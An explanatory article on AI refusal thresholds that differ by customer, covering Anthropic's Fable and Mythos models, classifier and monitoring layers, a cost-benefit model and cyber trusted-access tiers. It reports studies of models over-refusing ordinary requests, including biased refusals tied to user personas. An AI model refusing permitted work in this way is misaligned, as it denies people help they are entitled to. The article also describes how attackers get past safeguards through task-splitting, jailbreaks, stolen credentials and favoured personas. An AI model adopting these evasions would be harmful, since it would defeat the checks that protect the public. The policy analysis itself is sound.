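# Should AI refusal thresholds differ by payment tier, contract or verified identity?

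## What does it mean for a refusal threshold to differ between users?

A refusal threshold is the level of judged risk above which an AI system declines, blocks or reroutes a request. If a provider sets different thresholds for different customers, two people who type the same words can get different answers. AI companies now vary the threshold by customer in fields such as computer security and biology.

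Anthropic's Claude models provide a clear example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is offered to the general public with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is offered with looser safeguards in those fields to organisations that have applied and passed vetting. "Safeguards" here covers the model's trained refusals, the automated checks around the model, and the monitoring and account rules that limit misuse. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) names Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

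Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure usage) and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices the public pays for Fable.

The looser setting makes little difference on scientific research tasks but a large one in writing attack code. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for the earlier 5.1 versions, describes a test on flaws in an outdated version of the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's defences and gave Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. Mythos wrote a full working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into control of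 the program, in 245 of the 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 has identical weights (the numbers that training fixes), but a member of the public who asks it for an exploit will not get that performance.

### How the system handles a request

Suppose a Fable user asks for a working exploit. This request is dual-use because a security tester could use the exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a criminal could use it to break in.

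Some of the protection is in the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse malicious requests, and Fable and Mythos share these trained refusals because they share the same weights. In tests before the 5.1 release, Anthropic found that Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with dual-use and harmless security tasks. Mythos 5.1 keeps its trained refusals, although the system card loosely describes it in one place as having "no safeguards". The version without any safeguards is a separate "helpful-only" one, which Anthropic also uses in some tests.

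Trained refusals are a poor way to tell users apart because the model has little information beyond the conversation, and anyone can type that they have permission to attack a system. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

The next layer is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and triggers a block or a fallback. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs this check in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes text, and escalates anything that looks related to hacking. A larger classifier, a language model trained only for this task, then examines just the escalated conversations. The system uses both results to decide whether to block a conversation.

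What the user sees next depends on the settings. A plain block stops the answer, while a fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model, whose reply the user gets instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, so the request for an exploit goes to Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that the company rated Fable 5.1's cyber ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and published no separate cyber scores for Fable.

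Few users encounter any of this. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and it promised to tell users whenever one occurred.

Anthropic monitors accounts as well as individual requests. An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may miss the pattern. At the June launch, Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days. It also wanted the records to spot new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and to find harmless requests that the classifiers had wrongly blocked. If the company suspects misuse, it can warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or close the account.

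Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every account using that model starts with the same ones. A provider can still shift them a little for a particular account by placing instructions before the conversation. On Anthropic's own chat site, such instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

Classifiers are much easier to vary, and Anthropic varies them by field as well as by customer. In June it lifted the cyber safeguards for a small group of network defenders. For biologists, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. An account therefore has a separate threshold for each field. Thresholds can also differ between users of a model sold under a single name. For example, vetted security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

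The remaining settings also vary between users. Developers who reach Fable through the API configure the fallback themselves. Monitoring depends partly on the contract, because some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's June rule overrode that term for its most capable models. By November, 30-day retention had become the default, but eligible customers can keep zero data retention for now. A planned system will run the automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own infrastructure.

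### What a threshold is: the August 2026 biology update

In a simplified model, a classifier gives each request *x* a risk score *s(x)*, and the system blocks the request if the score is greater than a threshold *t*. A false positive is a harmless request that scores above *t* and gets blocked, while a false negative is a harmful one that scores below *t* and gets through. If thresholds differ between users, *t* depends on who is asking and in which field.

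Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology classifier is a real example. The company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a precise classifier takes time to build, and that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it accepted a great many false positives in order to release the model early.

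Anthropic sorts biology requests into four bands, ordered from benign to harmful. The first is clearly benign content. The second is a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. The third is dual-use content, and the fourth is clearly harmful content. Every request on the harmful side of the classifier's boundary goes to the weaker model.

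Dual-use requests are hard to judge. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in humans. Growing a dangerous pathogen is a step towards making a live vaccine against it. A request for help with such work can look much the same whoever sends it, and Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

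At launch the boundary was far towards the benign end, so the safety margin was very wide. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates safeguarded content from allowed content, and described benign uses in detail. It got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. This moved the boundary towards the harmful end and narrowed the safety margin. In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests than the old one.

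The newly allowed requests were mostly everyday ones, such as making sense of a lab result, understanding symptoms or studying biology for a course. Clinicians also got more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the continued blocks on virology and toxicology. Anthropic conceded that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

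Anthropic describes two changes in that update, a moved boundary and a more discerning classifier. Moving *t* lets more requests through, both benign and harmful. Improving *s*, the classifier's ability to tell a benign request from a dual-use one, can cut false positives without letting more harm through. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed, because it counts fallbacks rather than mistakes. Anthropic gives no figure for harmful requests the classifier misses, and reports only that it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

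Where the threshold should be also depends on the model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The same person asking the same question can therefore face a stricter threshold on a stronger model.

The August change applied to all users without requiring them to prove anything. Differences between users begin with the dual-use band, which stayed closed to the public but which Anthropic intends to open to researchers through trusted-access programs. These programs give vetted users looser safeguards in one field.

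### The threshold and the usage policy

A provider also has a usage policy, its written rules on what people may use the models for. The policy and the threshold overlap, but neither follows from the other. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Suppose an engineer wants to look for flaws in a device her company makes. The policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or is authorized to test. If she has the source code, Fable 5.1 will help her, as it will any user at any level of access. If she has only the compiled binary, the machine-readable form in which software usually ships, the classifiers block the search even though the policy permits it, because Anthropic considers that technique more commonly used for attacks.

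Conversely, a customer with relaxed cyber safeguards still violates the policy by using the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities in a network without the owner's authorization, even though this may not trigger a classifier. Loosening a safeguard does not change what the policy permits. Much of what the policy forbids, such as spam and plagiarism, lies outside the fields that Fable's special classifiers cover, so enforcement there depends on the model's training and on action against accounts.

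Universal prohibitions forbid or block some uses for everyone in a program, whatever their tier. Anthropic's policy has a long list of standards that apply to all users and uses, including bans on developing biological weapons and on sexual content involving minors. However, Anthropic reserves the right to tailor use restrictions by contract for certain government customers where it judges the remaining protections adequate.

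### What can move a threshold

A provider might set a different refusal threshold based on a customer's payment tier, contract, verified identity, or age.

A payment tier is a customer's subscription or contract level, from free to enterprise. It commonly determines which models the customer can use, how much and how fast. These differences do not in themselves change the refusal threshold. For example, someone who pays extra for Fable's fast mode gets a quicker answer, but the request still passes through Fable's safeguards.

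A contract can bind the customer to duties and change what the provider stores or permits. Identity verification means checking that a person or organisation is who they say they are, usually with official documents. It gives the provider a name that was checked outside the conversation, which no prompt can supply. Proof of age is a narrower check that some companies use to unlock adult content. It would not unlock sexually explicit material at Anthropic, whose policy rules it out for adults too.

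Two terms apply across these four. **Earned access** means looser safeguards that a provider grants based on evidence about the user and duties the user accepts. **Bought access** means looser safeguards that a user gets by payment alone. Paid access can still be earned access. Mythos and Fable customers pay the same rate per token, for example, but an organisation has to apply and pass vetting to move from Fable to Mythos.

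Some arrangements are hard to classify. Proof of age is evidence about the user, but it need not come with any duty. A contract can impose duties on a customer even if the provider has checked very little about them. Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. An enterprise contract is therefore enough to use Mythos, as with bought access, but only through a tool built for one defensive job. The threshold for the customer's ordinary requests to Fable does not change.

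## Why give different people different answers to the same request?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example of a dual-use request, in which a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A provider that sees only the question has to treat them the same way. If it also has reliable information about who is asking, it can sometimes help one and refuse the other.

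### A rule for when to help

Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is malicious, *H* the harm that follows from helping a malicious person, and *B* the benefit of helping an honest one. If refusing counts as zero, helping has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*. The provider should help when this is above zero, which means when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *H* gives

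*p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *H*.

The left side is the odds of malice, meaning the number of malicious people who send this request for each honest person who does. So the provider should help when these odds are below *B*/*H*. *B* and *H* depend mostly on the request, while the odds depend on who is asking.

A fact about the user is a signal that can change those odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of malice by the share of malicious people who show the signal divided by the share of honest people who show it. If both groups show it equally often, the odds stay the same, even if the signal looks respectable.

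In an example with invented numbers, one requester in 10,000 is malicious, so the odds of malice are 1 to 9,999. The harm *H* is 20,000 times the benefit *B*, so the provider should help only if the odds are below 1 to 20,000. The odds here are about twice that, so a provider that can't tell requesters apart should refuse everyone. A provider may be able to learn more by running a check on applicants or looking at whether they have a paid plan.

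| What the provider knows | Honest people | Malicious people | Odds multiplied by | New odds of malice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1 | 1 to 9,999 | Refuse |
| Passed the check | 80% | 8% | 0.1 | 1 to 99,990 | Help |
| Failed the check | 20% | 92% | 4.6 | about 1 to 2,170 | Refuse |
| Has a paid plan | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 6,666 | Refuse |

If a million people each send one request and 100 of them are malicious, helping everyone produces a benefit of 999,900 *B* and a harm of 2,000,000 *B*, a net loss. With the check, 799,920 honest people and 8 malicious ones get through, for a benefit of about 800,000 *B* and a harm of 160,000 *B*. The check would still be worth running if just under 40% of malicious applicants passed, because it only has to halve the odds that a person being helped is malicious.

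The paid plan raises the odds by half because the example assumes that criminals are more likely to pay than ordinary users. That assumption is not a finding. If the two shares were swapped, the odds would fall only to about 1 to 15,000 and the provider should still refuse, so even a signal in the right direction may be too weak to change the decision.

An honest person who fails the check now looks 4.6 times as suspect as before. In this example, that doesn't change the answer to their request, because the provider was already refusing strangers. But if *H* were only 5,000 times *B*, the provider would help a stranger and refuse someone who had failed the check. An honest person whose paperwork might not pass would then do better not to apply.

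Tiers are also useful only for some sizes of harm. With these figures, *H* must be between 9,999 and 99,990 times *B*. Below that range, the provider can help strangers without a check. Above it, the provider should refuse even the people who pass, so universal prohibitions on things like building biological weapons make sense there.

Nobody knows *p* or *H* with any precision. People who apply for looser safeguards may also differ from ordinary users. If applicants are ten times as likely to be malicious, a check that cuts those odds tenfold only brings them back to the level of ordinary users.

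### Deterrence through attribution

An identity check can reduce misuse even if it doesn't help the provider tell honest applicants from malicious ones. Suppose every applicant has to show a passport, and everyone has one. Honest and malicious people pass equally often, so passing isn't evidence of honesty. But applicants know the provider can now connect each request to their name, which deters some people who would have asked for attack code anonymously.

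Verified identity deters misuse by raising the chance that someone traces it to the attacker. A would-be attacker goes ahead if the gain from the misuse is larger than *q* × *C*, where *q* is that chance and *C* is what they lose if the misuse is traced to them. This deterrence through attribution differs from prediction, which picks out the safer people in a population without changing how many people in it try to do harm.

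Prediction and deterrence fail with different people. A scientist with a real job and a clean record who decides to do something terrible will pass almost any predictive check, but might still hold back because the lab's name is on the account. The threat of being identified does little against someone who uses a stolen identity, lives beyond the reach of the police or doesn't mind getting caught.

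Deterrence also depends on someone keeping records after sign-up, reviewing them and acting on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, would require identity, logging and revocation for the most capable systems, so that every use is traceable to an accountable party. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has much less to trace, even if it has verified the customer's name.

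Wybitul treats ordinary ID checks mainly as a source of audit trails and deterrence, and puts their cost at under $2 per user. For riskier material, the proposal relies on professional certificates, which give some evidence of whether the holder can handle it responsibly. Neither proposal measures how many attackers would be deterred by having their names recorded. Deterrence would be hard to separate from screening, because a criminal who gives up when asked for a passport also lowers the share of malicious people among those who pass.

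### The published case for tiers

The idea is older than the current programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described it when OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models only through its own servers, to users it had approved. "Structured access" means that people can use an AI system without getting a copy of it, so the developer can control use through procedures as well as software. For instance, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing medicine from the training data. It could also give different types of user different levels of access, monitor what they do and cut off those who break the rules.

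Shevlane's main argument is that a developer can't make technical know-how safe by sharing only part of it, because users will know either too little to do anything or enough to do whatever they like. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users could either get no text or find substitute code online and use the full model. Offering the model as a service on the developer's servers avoids this problem. It also lets the developer withdraw access later, which isn't possible once users have downloaded the model.

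Wybitul applies the idea to individual answers. The provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, it can refuse and name the missing credential. In a borderline case, it might answer but log the exchange more closely.

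The proposal is meant to fix both over-refusals, which block honest people, and under-refusals, which let attackers get answers by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking ones. If the system refuses such grey-area questions by default, attackers need a credential to get an answer, however cleverly they phrase the question.

Wybitul claims that asking for proof is a strict improvement on over-refusing, because the provider can ask only where it would otherwise have refused. This is right about honest users, who lose nothing and in some cases gain, but it is too strong as a claim about safety. In the worked example, refusing everyone lets no malicious person through, while the check lets through 8 in every 100. The provider accepts that harm because the benefit is larger. Wybitul replies that providers can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, but the paper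 is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test this.

Fixing under-refusals means honest users must pass verification to keep getting answers they already had. Wybitul estimates an upper limit on this burden for pathogen biology. A badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect about 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that an existing classifier system wrongly refuses. The burden would be uneven, because most users would never notice the check while a virologist would face it all day.

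*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a case that depends less on suspicion. It introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. According to the report, developers often decide on access by looking at harmful uses, without asking whether important defenders could use the same capability safely. But attackers can turn to open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or, in the case of some intelligence services, build their own. If a provider refuses everyone, attackers may have tools that defenders lack.

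Attackers have alternatives, which lowers *H* in the decision rule because only the extra harm counts. Defenders suffer damage when they go without help, which raises *B*, and both changes favour helping.

The report describes three approaches, depending on how dangerous the capability is:

- **Promote Access**, for low-risk capabilities: release them widely and encourage defenders to use them.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk ones: check who customers are and control which capabilities each of them gets.
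- **Deny by Default**, for the highest-risk ones: give access to a select few defenders or, in the extreme case, only to the developer and governments.

It ranks defenders by how securely they can use the tool and by how much others depend on them. A software supplier whose repairs protect millions of people would rank above an equally honest small business. The two differ in *B*. In the worked example, an applicant whose honest work is worth three times as much should get help even at the original odds of 1 to 9,999, because the limit rises to about 1 to 6,667. The provider still has to confirm that the applicant is that supplier.

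One of the report's sample schemes would give many white-hat hackers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed, monitored access to dual-use abilities such as writing exploits. Another avoids lowering anyone's threshold by having the operator of a very capable system keep it almost entirely to itself, run simulated attacks for other organisations and give them only the results.

By 2026 AI companies had adopted part of this approach. The people who introduced the term wrote in a follow-up for Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into stronger defences at the organisations that need them most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the company programs important but limited in scope and want the US government to take the lead.

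The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is less hopeful about access controls in general, saying that they may gain time by slowing the spread of offensive capabilities but are unlikely to last. If that is right, the best refusal threshold for a given capability will change. As attackers become able to get the capability elsewhere, helping with it adds less harm, and there is less reason to vet people.

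### The case for one threshold for everyone

A single threshold is simpler to run because the provider needs no vetting staff, no store of passport scans and no procedure for when a vetted researcher changes jobs. Outsiders can also test the safeguards from any account and know that the results apply to every user. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that managed access is more complex to administer and may require new technical measures. Wybitul acknowledges that a system linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

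A provider can also get some of the benefits of tiers by improving its classifiers, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 biology update. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found signs that many models have room to improve in this way. The study gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in matched sets that kept the task the same and varied only how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model that best separated risky targets from benign ones, xAI's Grok 4.20, ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more benign requests than earlier versions but was no better at catching dual-use ones.

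This is a good reason to improve the classifier first, but there is still a case for tiers, because no classifier can separate an honest person from a malicious one if both type the same words.

A single threshold burdens some people more than others. A strict biology threshold deprives a virologist of a useful tool but doesn't affect someone who never asks about pathogens. This weakens another argument against tiers, that equal treatment means nobody should get a worse answer because of who they are. A provider can also treat people equally by applying the same entry conditions to everyone, though this justifies tiers only if the conditions are relevant to the risk and people can realistically meet them. Some biosafety certificates exist only in certain countries, for example, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one.

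Tiers also give attackers a reason to forge or steal credentials. A forged certificate or a vetted company's password might unlock exploit-writing, which neither would do under a single threshold. The reward grows as the gap between tiers widens. Attackers can get around a single threshold too, using a jailbreak or a series of innocent-looking questions and no credential at all. But forging a document takes more effort than rewording a prompt, leaves more evidence, and gives the provider an account to close. In the worked example, tiers remain worthwhile until about 40% of malicious applicants get in. However, that figure counts each person as one request, and a single stolen account could send thousands.

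Shevlane responds to a broader objection, that controlled access concentrates power in AI companies. He argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release spreads power less than people assume. It lets everyone use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it, just as selling handcuffs to the public wouldn't spread the power to make arrests. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on outside rules that a company's own access program may not have.

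### Verified facts and unproven cues

A signal helps distinguish honest people from malicious ones only while the two groups differ in how often they show it. A verified fact preserves that difference because it is hard to fake, whereas anyone can type a false claim into a chat.

Suppose a model refused less often whenever a user wrote "I'm a nurse". At first the claim might be mildly reassuring. Once the trick became known, every malicious user would type it, while perhaps one honest user in five would mention a job. With these invented figures, the claim would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by five. A system should therefore give such claims little weight, and might even treat them as a warning.

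Models can also respond to cues unrelated to the risk, such as a user's race, education or taste in sport. This can emerge from training without anyone choosing it as a policy. Two experiments from 2024 found large effects in models now several generations old.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. They began each conversation with a short biography of the user, then made a sensitive request that the model refused only some of the time. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each identity, and the experiment covered more than 225,000 requests. The model was more likely to refuse political requests that clashed with the user's stated politics. It refused conservative-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservative personas and 76% for liberal ones. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the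 time for conservative personas and 40% for liberal ones.

When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused younger, female and Asian-American personas more often. It also refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans. Each group was represented by only five machine-written biographies, some of them stereotyped, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about real users. The security problem is clearer, because an attacker could exploit such biases by posing as the kind of user the model refuses less often, as the researchers warn.

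In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found that models refused even ordinary quiz questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, adding a short user biography before each question. Claude refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

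Some of Claude's replies to less educated users were condescending or mocked broken English. Claude also refused to answer some users' questions on topics including nuclear power, anatomy and weapons, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. The user biographies were artificial and may have exaggerated the effect. Even so, these refusals did not improve safety, because a multiple-choice science question is no more dangerous when a villager asks it.

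Newer evidence on demographic cues is more mixed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion and disability. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, the model had to take on the persona itself. When asked to rate offensive text, Llama 2-13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also hardly ever refused, but Google's Gemma 2 did worse than its predecessor. The choice of model and task mattered a great deal, and the paper concludes that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

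Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that imply it through dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 sentence fragments about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a White man. Writing the instruction in African American English or Singapore English brought its refusals close to zero.

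Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright policy blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. This casts doubt on their explanation for the gap, which is that safety filters react to explicit identity words. A user who gets evasive replies more often because of his stated race still gets worse service, but the experiment provides little evidence of how the model assesses danger.

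Claims of expertise are closer to what trusted-access programs check. If models treated everyone who claimed expertise as an expert, there would be little need for the programs. In medicine, such claims seem to have little effect. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that models refused 8% of health questions with no role attached, 5% of those from practitioners and 15% of those from patients. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Before scoring the answers, they predicted that experts would get fewer warnings.

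The models didn't consistently give fewer warnings to users who claimed a credential. They included a warning in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% of answers to self-described physicians and 89.6% of answers to self-described researchers. But warnings on harmless questions are a mild form of caution, and a model might respond differently to a claimed credential when the request is dangerous.

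Computer security provides a more realistic test, and there models refused more often when requests mentioned authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

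Students might have mentioned their authorisation mostly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. So the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the claim but keep the task, and the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, where attackers often pretend to be security researchers. It is reasonable to distrust a claim that anyone can make, but doing so leaves honest defenders with no way to explain themselves in the chat. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 showed that not every model reacts this way.

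In a smaller test, Weidener and colleagues had the developer vouch for the user. They gave five models 36 of their biology prompts under four versions of the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation. One version described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher at a regulated institution, and another told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four versions. The other three models' rates changed by between 27 and 87 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse.

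The Claude models' answers probably changed so little because most of their refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's API, and a sentence vouching for the user didn't turn that filter off. To give a real researcher a different answer, the provider has to verify the credential itself and change the filter's settings for that account.

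## How do security professionals get looser safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their cyber safeguards for security professionals whose credentials they have checked. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber, which now has two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of organisations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Glasswing began with around 50 partners, mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands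 access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

Even 200 organisations are a small share of those that defend software. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that widening access further would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week after the June expansion, it announced Fable 5 for the public with dual-use cyber work blocked, so the model could not help security testers who needed exploits.

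Anthropic already had a smaller scheme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program, which began in mid-April. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free program, open to applications, for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access until 6 October, when Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos. Security teams can now apply to use Mythos, which was previously available almost exclusively to Glasswing partners.

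### Anthropic's three tiers

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. A red team does this by imitating a real attacker. The table lists the current tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Several rows mention an API key, which is a password that a program uses to reach the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
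|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
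| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Business check, description of the work, proof of professional offensive testing | Business check, authority to test such systems, list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, the same key rule, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection |
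| Users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test things like flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, because they are protecting their systems rather than attacking them.

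The proof for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A testing firm needs one item in its own name. This can be a recent credit in the CVE catalogue (the public list of known software flaws), the authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

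- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's in-house red team has to document the company's security program, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty that has paid outside researchers for at least a year. It must also name its lead, give its approximate size, provide some evidence of skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Government red teams don't have to document a security program, but the other requirements still apply.

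Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible because a criminal can write a profile in an afternoon but would find it much harder to produce a year-old business with two certified testers.

The security controls address a different danger, the theft of an honest, vetted user's account. Applicants attest that they have these controls. Anthropic appears to take their word for some, such as background checks, but it enforces others in software. In the Console, its site for developers, a Defense workspace accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and the two higher tiers work only with API keys turned off. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page can't capture, and will stop accepting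 long-lived API keys.

After approval, an administrator assigns the looser safeguards to particular workspaces or roles, so thresholds can differ within a single company. Anthropic suggests Red Team Access for red teamers, Defense Access for other security staff and for developers and other employees whose work touches on security, and neither for everyone else. If a company exceeds its seat limit in the Console, every workspace loses the looser safeguards until the company is back within the limit. Companies on Team subscriptions can't divide access this way. If a small security company on a Team plan gets Defense Access, its receptionist has the same looser threshold as its analysts, although Anthropic has verified only the company and the person who applied.

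No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. Read literally, this list rules out help with a denial-of-service attack even against the customer's own website. The tiers apply only to cybersecurity, and the usage policy still applies in full.

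### OpenAI's route from one check to two tiers

OpenAI started its program on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that restrictions aimed at attackers had got in the way of honest security work. Verified users would meet less of this friction, but they still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.

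The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Willison also found OpenAI's announcement of the next stage hard to follow.

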